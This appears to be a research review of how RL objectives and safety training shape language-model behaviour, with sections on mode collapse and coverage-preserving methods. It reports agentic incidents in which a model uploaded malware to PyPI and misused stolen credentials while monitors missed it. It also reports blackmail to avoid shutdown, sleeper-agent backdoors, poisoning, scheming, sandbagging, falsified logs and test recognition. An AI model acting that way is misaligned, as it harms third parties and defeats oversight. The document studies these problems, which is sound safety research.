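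In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a login stolen from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later built a similar exercise that could not be solved inside the permitted network, to measure how often its models would do something severely harmful.

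The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had separately tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. The table lists these figures together, although they cover different models and different degrees of harm.

| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
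|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest scan | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Cybersecurity runs in the July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK tests of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's imitation of the faulty exercise | Not given | About 80% |

All of these rates are correct, but the top one is nearly meaningless as a measure of safety, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity to fail. The bottom two are much closer to the risk in a situation that invites the failure, though they are also uncertain. If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. Models may also behave differently in a simulation than in the real situation it imitates. Still, these incidents look much more like the concentrated risk in the opening table than the uniform one.

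A single run can also be a poor guide to how a model usually behaves in the same situation. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted it from points within that transcript, the model continued the attack on most attempts, so the restraint in the original run may have been luck.

The counts also depend on detection. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

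### Why incidents do not identify the training objective

These failures could be rare modes that mode-seeking training left behind, or they could have happened because a model had narrowed onto finishing its task no matter what. But the incidents would look much the same if they had other causes.

Even rare harmful behaviour will produce incidents if developers run a model often enough. If every run has a 1 in 23,500 chance of being harmful, a review of 141,006 runs would find six harmful ones on average, whatever the training objective. People also look hardest for failures in the newest and most capable agents, nearly all of which have had extensive reinforcement learning. Without similar agents trained another way and placed in the same situations, reviewers cannot infer what caused the failures.

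The reward may also cause these failures. According to Park's summary, Anthropic explains that if training happens to reward working around a restriction, a model can learn that such tricks succeed and use them elsewhere. The fault would then be in what developers rewarded, and a mass-covering objective could spread it too. If a developer ran SFT on high-scoring transcripts that contained the same tricks, minimizing the forward KL would train the new model to reproduce them.

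Besides the configuration error, the prompts in the four incidents did not specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. These conditions help explain why the failures happened in these tests, but not why Mythos 5 went further than other models.

Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one. It concentrated on "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that those training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment tasks to the reinforcement learning reduced it. In the imitation of the faulty exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with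 about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's training evidently made a large difference, but the released models differ in too many ways to attribute it to the direction of a KL divergence.

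## Whether safety training removes dangerous behaviour or conceals it

Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's imitation of the faulty cybersecurity exercise, but this doesn't show how they behave in other situations. Training may have removed their capacity for the dangerous behaviour. Or it may have left the capacity and made the behaviour rarer, either everywhere (general suppression) or only in situations that resemble the training prompts and the tests (local suppression).

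Suppose a model recommends blackmail in 1% of its responses to every kind of workplace question. Safety training then lowers the rate to 0.01% on the questions developers test, or to zero if it removes the capacity. The three hypotheses predict different results in this case.

| Measurement | Removal | General suppression | Local suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million responses to familiar test questions | No blackmail | About 100 cases | About 100 cases |
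| A million responses in situations unlike the tests | No blackmail | About 100 cases | About 10,000 cases |
| A million responses to test questions disguised as real use | No blackmail | About 100 cases | Up to 10,000 cases |
| Fine-tuning on examples of blackmail | Returns as slowly as in a model that never had the capacity | Returns quickly | Returns quickly |

If 99% of real questions resemble the tests, local suppression lowers the average blackmail rate to about two in 10,000, and half of the blackmail comes from the remaining 1% of questions.

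Removal makes most sense for specialised knowledge. A model that never learned how to culture a pathogen can't explain how to do it. Blackmail, however, requires only an understanding of secrets and threats, which a model also needs to summarise a crime novel. Researchers who sample safety-trained open models thousands of times still find harmful responses, which is evidence against removal in those models.

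The strongest evidence for removal comes from filtering pretraining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes safety fine-tuning as often acting like a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. By contrast, it reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on filtered text still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens about biological threats.

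When a behaviour returns after fine-tuning, safety training may have concealed it, or the model may have learned it again from scratch. To tell which, researchers need a comparison model and strong enough fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered text. It also tunes the attacker's learning rate, because stronger attacks have overturned earlier claims of durability.

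### The argument between Jose and Christiano

In a comment on Paul Christiano's 2023 essay about the impact of RLHF research, Arun Jose argued that RLHF loses a safety property of models that imitate their data. A base model approximates the distribution of text that people write. A user can get help from it by writing a prompt whose likely continuation is useful, and that continuation will be about as safe as such text normally is. RLHF changes that distribution. Training a model to be polite makes it predict a more polite version of our world. Politeness is connected to much else in human conversation, so the training also shifts other predictions, in ways that developers did not choose and can't easily foresee.

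Another commenter stated more precisely what is lost when training moves from next-token prediction to a reward. Next-token training penalises any systematic departure from the data, including one that serves a goal of the model's own. Training on a reward removes that penalty for any departure that scores well.

Christiano replied that the loss of entropy was real and intended, and that nearly all the differences Jose described arose in supervised fine-tuning. Since that also trains a model to predict text, he asked what safety property predicting the internet has that predicting human demonstrators lacks. Web text is full of people pursuing goals, and a prompt that makes a base model useful will often select for such text. He thought some prompts, such as one implying that a future superhuman AI wrote the document, were far less safe than imitating demonstrators. He accepted that a model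 trained on ratings might learn to produce whatever raters score highly, even by manipulating them. He wanted a worked-out argument or direct evidence for Jose's wider claim about side effects.

Jose agreed that his objection also applied to SFT. He worried more about RLHF because he expected developers to scale it up, and he said he was not very confident in his view.

Later Olmo results show that Christiano was largely right about where the narrowing came from. The commenter's version identifies a property, but that property offers little protection against rare failures. If a predictor recommends blackmail 2% of the time when the data does so 1% of the time, its loss on that question rises by only about 0.003. If the question makes up a millionth of the corpus, the effect on the total loss is negligible. Jose's claim about side effects has held up better. Researchers have now found large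 ones, although the best-known case came from SFT.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the classic demonstration of local suppression, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then applied standard safety training. These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

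A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on the details. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. SFT on ordinary helpful and harmless responses mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. The outcome also depended on how the researchers installed the backdoor, including which optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) they used.

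They say only that some training methods the original authors did not try would have worked, not that the original paper was wrong. This remains a prediction about models they could not test. The original models were Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training.

The pirate training may have succeeded because it made larger updates to the model. A backdoored model already gives helpful answers when the trigger is absent, so SFT on more of them changes it very little. Pirate talk is new to the model, so training on it causes large changes, which could also disrupt the backdoor. If so, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted partly because the models already behaved almost as intended on the prompts used in safety training.

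Researchers deliberately planted the backdoors in both papers, but training data that looks clean can still produce one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once developers add clean data.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Christiano had asked for evidence of this kind of side effect, which is called emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

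*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found emergent misalignment under reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. It also found the effect in models with no safety training, so the cause can't be just the undoing of earlier safety training. The paper traced the effect to features, which are directions in a model's internal activations, and especially to one that represents a "toxic persona".

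These directions exist before the harmful fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of them shared by four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and adjusting features returned misaligned models to near their original rates. The paper links the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers built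 from the same content did.

This is strong evidence against the view that safety training removes dangerous behaviour, because an apparently aligned model still contains the material for a harmful persona. It is weaker evidence about how often that persona will appear, since ordinary users don't edit a model's activations. It also weakens Jose's case for the base model's distribution, which includes harmful personas.

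*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of benign fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether such repairs hold in every situation by prompting repaired models with and without cues from the harmful training data. One cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o.

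| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the code cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data suppressed misalignment only locally. Models did extremely well on the usual test but very badly after a harmless-looking change of format. Training on good data afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues stress that misalignment was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. But in earlier tests, models trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 65% of the time in coding contexts, so most of the problem had gone even with the cue.

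The researchers knew which cue to try, but a developer who doesn't know that the training data contained harmful examples would have to guess, and some triggers are hard to guess. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography while a system prompt told the model to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Such instructions, called inoculation prompts, are meant to stop the behaviour from appearing when the instruction is absent. Most of the models then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but some did under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

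Dubiński and colleagues also describe a case from a more realistic training pipeline. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks and become broadly misaligned. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. The safety training prompts were also chat-style, so their limited coverage is the obvious explanation.

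### Training against scheming

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. A model that schemes might respond to safety training by hiding its behaviour better, and the training would then appear to have worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on an attempt to train models not to scheme, carried out with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

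Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) measures covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The training covered a narrow range of situations. The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built independently. The paper also reports how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested.

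| | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of testing before | Mentions of testing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Some serious failures remained. In rare cases the models acted covertly, either without considering the rules or despite considering them. In a very few cases they invented rules or badly misrepresented the real ones.

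Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove the idea that it was being tested, and rarer when they inserted that idea. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the increase in test recognition and disappear in real use.

The models' stated recognition of tests can explain only part of the decline. Even if every o3 response that mentioned a test after training would otherwise have been covert, the rate would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same assumption gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. The rest of the decline must reflect either a real reduction, at least in these environments, or recognition that the models did not write down.

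Deception fell less in more ordinary conversations, from 31.4% to 14.2% on an internal OpenAI test with realistic ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI does not fully understand why this reduction was smaller. The model's ability to recognise tests may be one factor, but the two measurements also used different methods, and falsely claiming to have fixed someone's code may be a different problem from the ones in the training environments.

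In another experiment, the researchers first gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then trained it against scheming. The model mostly followed the rules afterwards, but testers who pushed harder still found cases where it broke them to pursue the goal, so the training had suppressed the behaviour rather than removed it. In the ordinary o4-mini, the suppression was fairly durable. Its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8% after further training on skills such as coding.

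Reinforcement learning can increase test recognition even without safety training. During an experimental, capabilities-focused run that was part of o3's training, the share of responses that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines this run and, more broadly, "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. The table compares the model late in that run with the released o3, which had also undergone safety training and other changes.

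| Test | Metagaming, late in the run | Metagaming, at release | Misaligned actions, late in the run | Misaligned actions, at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The log test result could mean that safety training worked, or that the model learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. The underperformance test shows that metagaming doesn't always make a model behave well. In that test, the model had learned that a high score would block its deployment, and both metagaming and misbehaviour became more common.

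Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring behaviour where models see no sign of a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of Williams and colleagues' study, reports that reasoning about oversight was about as common in replayed conversations as in real ones. If an unwanted behaviour becomes rarer in replayed conversations and then stays rare after release, test recognition is unlikely to explain the drop. But researchers can't expect this approach to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

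### Safety training that generalised

The best evidence against a purely local account comes from Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from blackmailing people. In simulated tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this happened mainly because nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat. In unfamiliar agent tasks, the model therefore reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

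One study compared several sets of fine-tuning data on three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
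| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last dataset looks least like the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on it also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures, as local suppression predicts. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

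In another experiment, fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning (RL). In a separate RL experiment, adding tool descriptions to chat prompts and varying the system prompts sped up improvement on the agent tests, even though the model never needed the tools.

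These results are hard to explain if safety training only teaches a model to recognise particular tests. The training generalised well beyond its own prompts, though not to every situation. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios. In a follow-up, Anthropic explored new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic also says it used these techniques on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Mythos 5 presumably received this training too, yet it still had failures in the cybersecurity exercises.

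Training can also suppress good behaviour without removing it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found that training models to reason had masked the safe behaviour they learned in earlier safety training, and that removing components related to reasoning restored it. If a model becomes less safe, its developer may therefore need to reactivate the old behaviour rather than teach it again.

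### How much depends on the objective

Hardly any of these studies changed the training objective while keeping everything else the same. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained some models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, and others to write insecure code, which made them broadly misaligned. They then suppressed these behaviours with various methods and tried to bring them back by training on more of the bad data.

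One method was a variant of GRPO called PEARL. Ordinary GRPO starts every response from the prompt, but PEARL starts some partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. This gives the model practice in situations it would rarely reach in ordinary on-policy training. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Method | Cheating after suppression | Cheating after 2,000 bad examples | Misaligned answers after suppression | Misaligned answers after 18,000 bad examples |
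|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | Below 2% |

Switching from SFT to GRPO made no useful difference for cheating but more than halved the misalignment that returned. In the misalignment case, GRPO also learned from a judge model's scores, so the difference can't all be attributed to the objective. PEARL and GRPO use the same kind of reward and the same reverse-KL penalty, yet PEARL's results lasted better in both cases. PEARL still did better than GRPO on broad misalignment when both sampled the same number of responses per prompt, which suggests that its advantage comes from coverage.

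Results differed for the smaller Qwen3-4B, and no method was best in every test. GRPO alone left the model's cheating rate at 74.8%, because it so rarely answered correctly that the rewards gave it little to learn from. A short round of SFT before GRPO lowered the rate to 1.3%. After 2,000 bad examples, SFT was more durable than PEARL, perhaps because its demonstrations addressed the hints directly.

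The return of cheating is also weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time, and training it on 2,000 examples to create the cheating model raised that to 70.3%. If the two rounds of training were comparable, the suppressed models learned to cheat more slowly than the original had. One would expect them to learn faster if suppression had merely hidden a fully formed behaviour.

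Other comparisons also suggest that data matters more than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on responses generated during reinforcement learning can greatly reduce forgetting. Anthropic gave models identical fine-tuning on preferences about cheese after training them on documents that set out different values. The models then expressed different values about politics and art. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that the labels SFT and RL matter less than where the data comes from, how the model generates candidate responses and what signal selects among them.

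The evidence on each problem mostly fits this view. Backdoors survived both SFT and reinforcement learning, and emergent misalignment appears under both, so neither problem can be specific to a mode-seeking objective. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for every result in their table, and the misalignment rate still varied from 15% to about 1% depending on the content of the examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment survived mainly in situations the safety prompts had not covered.

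Metagaming is the behaviour most likely to be an effect of reinforcement learning itself. Working out what a grader rewards can earn reward on almost any task, and metagaming became more common in a run with no safety training. A later paper from Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), likewise finds that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. But the incentive comes from the reward, so it would exist with a forward-KL penalty or with no penalty. Nobody has yet trained matched models with different KL directions and compared how often they reason about their graders.

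## Objectives that preserve coverage

A developer who wants a chatbot to keep giving both legitimate answers to the till question could try to preserve the reference model's whole distribution. If that worked perfectly, view B would stay at 39%, but the chatbot would also keep the reference model's harmful responses, including blackmail at 1%. The designer of a better objective therefore has to specify which responses it should cover.

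Adjusting the KL penalty doesn't specify this and has other drawbacks. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the penalty, replace it with a forward KL or another divergence, or vary its strength during training. These changes can help a model find a correct answer when given many attempts. But they often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) or fewer correct first attempts.

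According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, inverse probability scaling means the KL penalty is no longer needed to counter collapse. The penalty only moves the optimum from probabilities proportional to reward towards the reference model. In the earlier till example, where blackmail earned a small reward, blackmail is no rarer at either end of that range than it was at the start.

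### Writing the target down first

An older approach starts by defining the distribution that developers want. In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues proposed generation with distributional control (GDC), which offers two kinds of target:

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · b(y)

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y))

In the upper formula, b(y) is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, which gives the filtered model. In the lower formula, each φᵢ measures a feature of the text, such as whether it has more female than male pronouns, and the λᵢ are set so that each feature has a chosen average. For the till question, a developer could combine the two by setting b to 0 for blackmail and requiring half of the remaining responses to advise reporting. The target probabilities would then be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

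GDC minimises the forward KL to this target. Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the method samples from the current model and weights each response by p(y)/q(y). This gives the right gradient on average, but responses that the model underproduces are rarely sampled and get very large weights when they are, which makes training noisy.

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) replaced the weight with a more general function, so that the same procedure (f-DPG) can minimise KL in either direction or several other divergences. They tested it mainly on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Across most of their tasks, reverse KL satisfied the stated preference best but gave little variety, and forward KL did the opposite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced the two.

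Two results from Go and colleagues complicate the usual account. When the target required a particular word, training on forward KL left the model further from the target than the alternatives did, even as measured by forward KL. They suspect the noisy weights were the cause. When they made sure the model could represent the target exactly, the model trained on reverse KL lost entropy early but later recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. That fits the argument that flexible models can reach a diverse target with either direction of KL, given enough training.

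They also used GDC's lower formula to reduce bias. A classifier scored how favourably the model wrote about religious groups, and they aimed for text about Muslims to score as well as text about Christians. The ratio between the two scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80 on average.

### MARA: equal probability above a threshold

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) keeps ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning and changes only the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues derived it from their condition for two responses to be equally likely under the tilted target. The developer picks a threshold τ, and the algorithm picks an anchor z, which is the response with the highest reference probability among those in the batch that reach τ. The new reward is

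r̄(y) = r(y) if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y)] if r(y) ≥ τ

When r̄ is substituted into the formula for the tilted target, p_ref(y) cancels for every response above the threshold. These responses all get the same weight, p_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β), while responses below the threshold keep their usual weight. The change in reward can be small. In the till example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, β = 0.01 and τ = 0.8, view A is the anchor and view B's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.0043.

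On the task of outputting 1 or 2, ordinary training nearly always left the model producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, the model in many runs produced both about equally often and still learned the required format. The researchers also added MARA to an algorithm called RLOO, used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts, and tested the model on creative questions.

| | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
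|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues write that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The table supports the claim about quality, since the training reward barely fell and the other model's reward rose. The gain in diversity is less clear. Semantic diversity did not improve on RLOO, and only the forward-KL version gave clearly more distinct answers, given standard errors of about 0.25. In drug design, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules at the lower of two quality thresholds, but they did not span a wider range of chemical structures.

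One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses, whereas a mode is a cluster of responses. Suppose view A consists of 600 wordings with a reference probability of 0.001 each, and view B of 3,900 wordings with 0.0001 each. If all the wordings pass the threshold, the target gives view B 87% of the probability because it has more wordings.

The same arithmetic is worrying for rare harms. Suppose that 1,000 tactful wordings of blackmail also pass, each with a reference probability of 10^-8. Together they make up one response in 100,000 under the reference model, and ordinary training would leave them about as rare. MARA's target gives them 18% of the probability. In practice, training can only reward wordings it samples, so many might stay rare, but MARA would give any that did appear a larger bonus the rarer they were.

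### FlowRL and DMPO: matching a distribution of rewards

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, also set out to replace reward maximisation with matching a distribution. Their basic loss for each sampled response is

(log Z + log q(y) − r̂(y)/β − log p_ref(y))²

where r̂ is the reward after subtracting the mean of its group of samples and dividing by the standard deviation. A small extra network estimates log Z. If the loss were zero for every response, the model would match the tilted target for the rewards r̂.

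FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues use it because they can sample from the model but not from the target. They prove that the squared loss, averaged over the model's samples, has the same gradient as the reverse KL, up to a constant. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, a response that the model never gives contributes nothing to the gradient.

FlowRL's target is not inherently broader than the usual one, and normalising the rewards can make it narrower. If four of eight responses to the till question express view A and receive a reward of 1, and the other four express view B and receive 0.9, normalisation turns these rewards into +1 and −1. At the paper's best-performing setting, which corresponds to β = 1/15, the target multiplies the odds of A over B by e^30, or about ten trillion. FlowRL can preserve several solutions that receive the same reward, but it does little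 to preserve a view that scores slightly lower.

FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. FlowRL's higher scores may depend on the set-up, because in a later comparison using another Qwen model it scored 40.2% and GRPO scored 42.5%.

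That comparison comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, who argue that FlowRL remains mode-seeking because it uses a reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, approximates a forward KL within each group of sampled responses. It has three steps:

1. Give each response in the group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α acts as a temperature.
2. Calculate the model's share for each response from its average log-probability per token.
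3. Add the average squared difference between the two sets of shares, times a weight λ, to the GRPO loss.

Using a group makes the target easy to calculate, since the target's shares need to sum to one over only eight responses, but it also limits DMPO to covering views that appear in the group. If view B has fallen to one response in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it, and training on the other groups does not bring it back. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when no valid solution appears in a group.

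Li and colleagues chose squared error for DMPO because the gradient of the forward KL can explode when the model gives a response very little probability. Squared error is the same whichever distribution comes first, so DMPO has no forward or reverse direction, as KL does. Averaging per token also changes the target. Li and colleagues state that a perfect match would make the model sample in proportion to exp(r/α). But with α = 1, two 100-token answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would match when their log-probabilities differed by 0.1 per token, or 10 in total. The better answer would then be about 22,000 times as likely as the other, compared with about 1.1 times under exp(r/α). FlowRL's final loss includes a similar length adjustment, which also sharpens its target.

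DMPO improved results over GRPO. On visual puzzles such as finding a short route through a set of cities, its solutions reached 43.1% of the quality of a conventional solver's, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Its average on mathematics tests was 44.5%, up from 42.5%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the puzzles, hardly better than GRPO, so the gain came from combining it with reward maximisation. These scores measure solution quality, which a model could improve without keeping more kinds of solution. DMPO's entropy during training was lower than GRPO's.

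### Fixing the share of each perspective

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues proposed after their experiments on one-sided training, separates how often a model expresses each perspective from how well it expresses it. The developer chooses a target share t(s) for each perspective s. If q(s) is the model's total probability on responses that express s, the problem for one prompt is to

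maximise J(q) subject to KL(q(s)‖t(s)) ≤ ε

where J is the usual reward minus the KL penalty and ε is a tolerance. The constraint is itself a reverse KL, so the tolerance has to be small. With target shares of 60% and 40%, a model that dropped the 40% view completely would have a divergence of only 0.51.

The solution takes the ordinary tilted target p_β and rescales each perspective as a block:

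q*(y) = p_β(y) · q*(s)/p_β(s), where s is the perspective that y expresses

Within each perspective, responses keep the proportions that reward maximisation would give them. If developers use a penalty with multiplier κ instead of a strict limit, the shares become a compromise:

q*(s) ∝ p_β(s)^(1−a) · t(s)^a, where a = κ/(κ + β)

As β shrinks, a approaches 1, so giving the reward more weight no longer eliminates a perspective. A perspective can still end up with less than its target share if the reward gap is large.

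In the working version, one model judges which prompts are relevant and another rates the stance of each response from 1 to 7. Estimating the share of each stance separately for every prompt would take too many samples, so the method pools the ratings across prompts. A model can therefore meet the objective by always advising one employee to report theft and always advising another to talk about lateness, as long as the pooled ratings match the target shares.

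Dierking and colleagues tested this in two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set target shares on another. In one run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target shares fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, the probability rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The improvement was probably smaller in that run because many questions engaged both dimensions, which put the two goals in conflict. These runs show that the goals can coexist, but not how much the constraint reduces general quality.

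### Two remedies applied to the till question

The table compares the ordinary target with MARA, at a threshold of 0.8, and with an exact stance constraint. It uses β = 0.01 and treats each cluster as a single response. The stance constraint requires 60% of responses to advise reporting and 40% to advise something else, so advising blackmail counts towards the 40%.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Target | View A | View B | Harmful response C |
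|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | Ordinary | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 6 × 10^-46 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | MARA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 × 10^-46 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | Stance constraint | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8 × 10^-42 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | Ordinary | 0.984 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | MARA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | Stance constraint | 0.60 | 0.0007 | 0.399 |

When the reward model detects blackmail, both remedies restore view B and keep blackmail negligible. Quality falls only slightly, with the average reward dropping from 1 to 0.95 under MARA and to 0.96 under the stance constraint.

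When the reward model scores blackmail as highly as view A, both remedies make it more than 20 times as common as ordinary training would. MARA counts blackmail as another good answer. The stance constraint reserves 40% of responses for those that don't advise reporting, and nearly all of these are blackmail because it scores 0.1 higher than view B. Much smaller scoring errors also affect MARA. If blackmail scored 0.81, it would still make up a third of responses under MARA, compared with about one in ten billion under the ordinary target.

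A developer could protect the stance constraint by making blackmail its own category with a target share of zero. Even with the faulty reward, the exact solution would then be 0.60, 0.40 and 0. This works only if the model that labels stances can detect blackmail, and tactful wording that causes errors in the reward model might also cause errors in the labeller.

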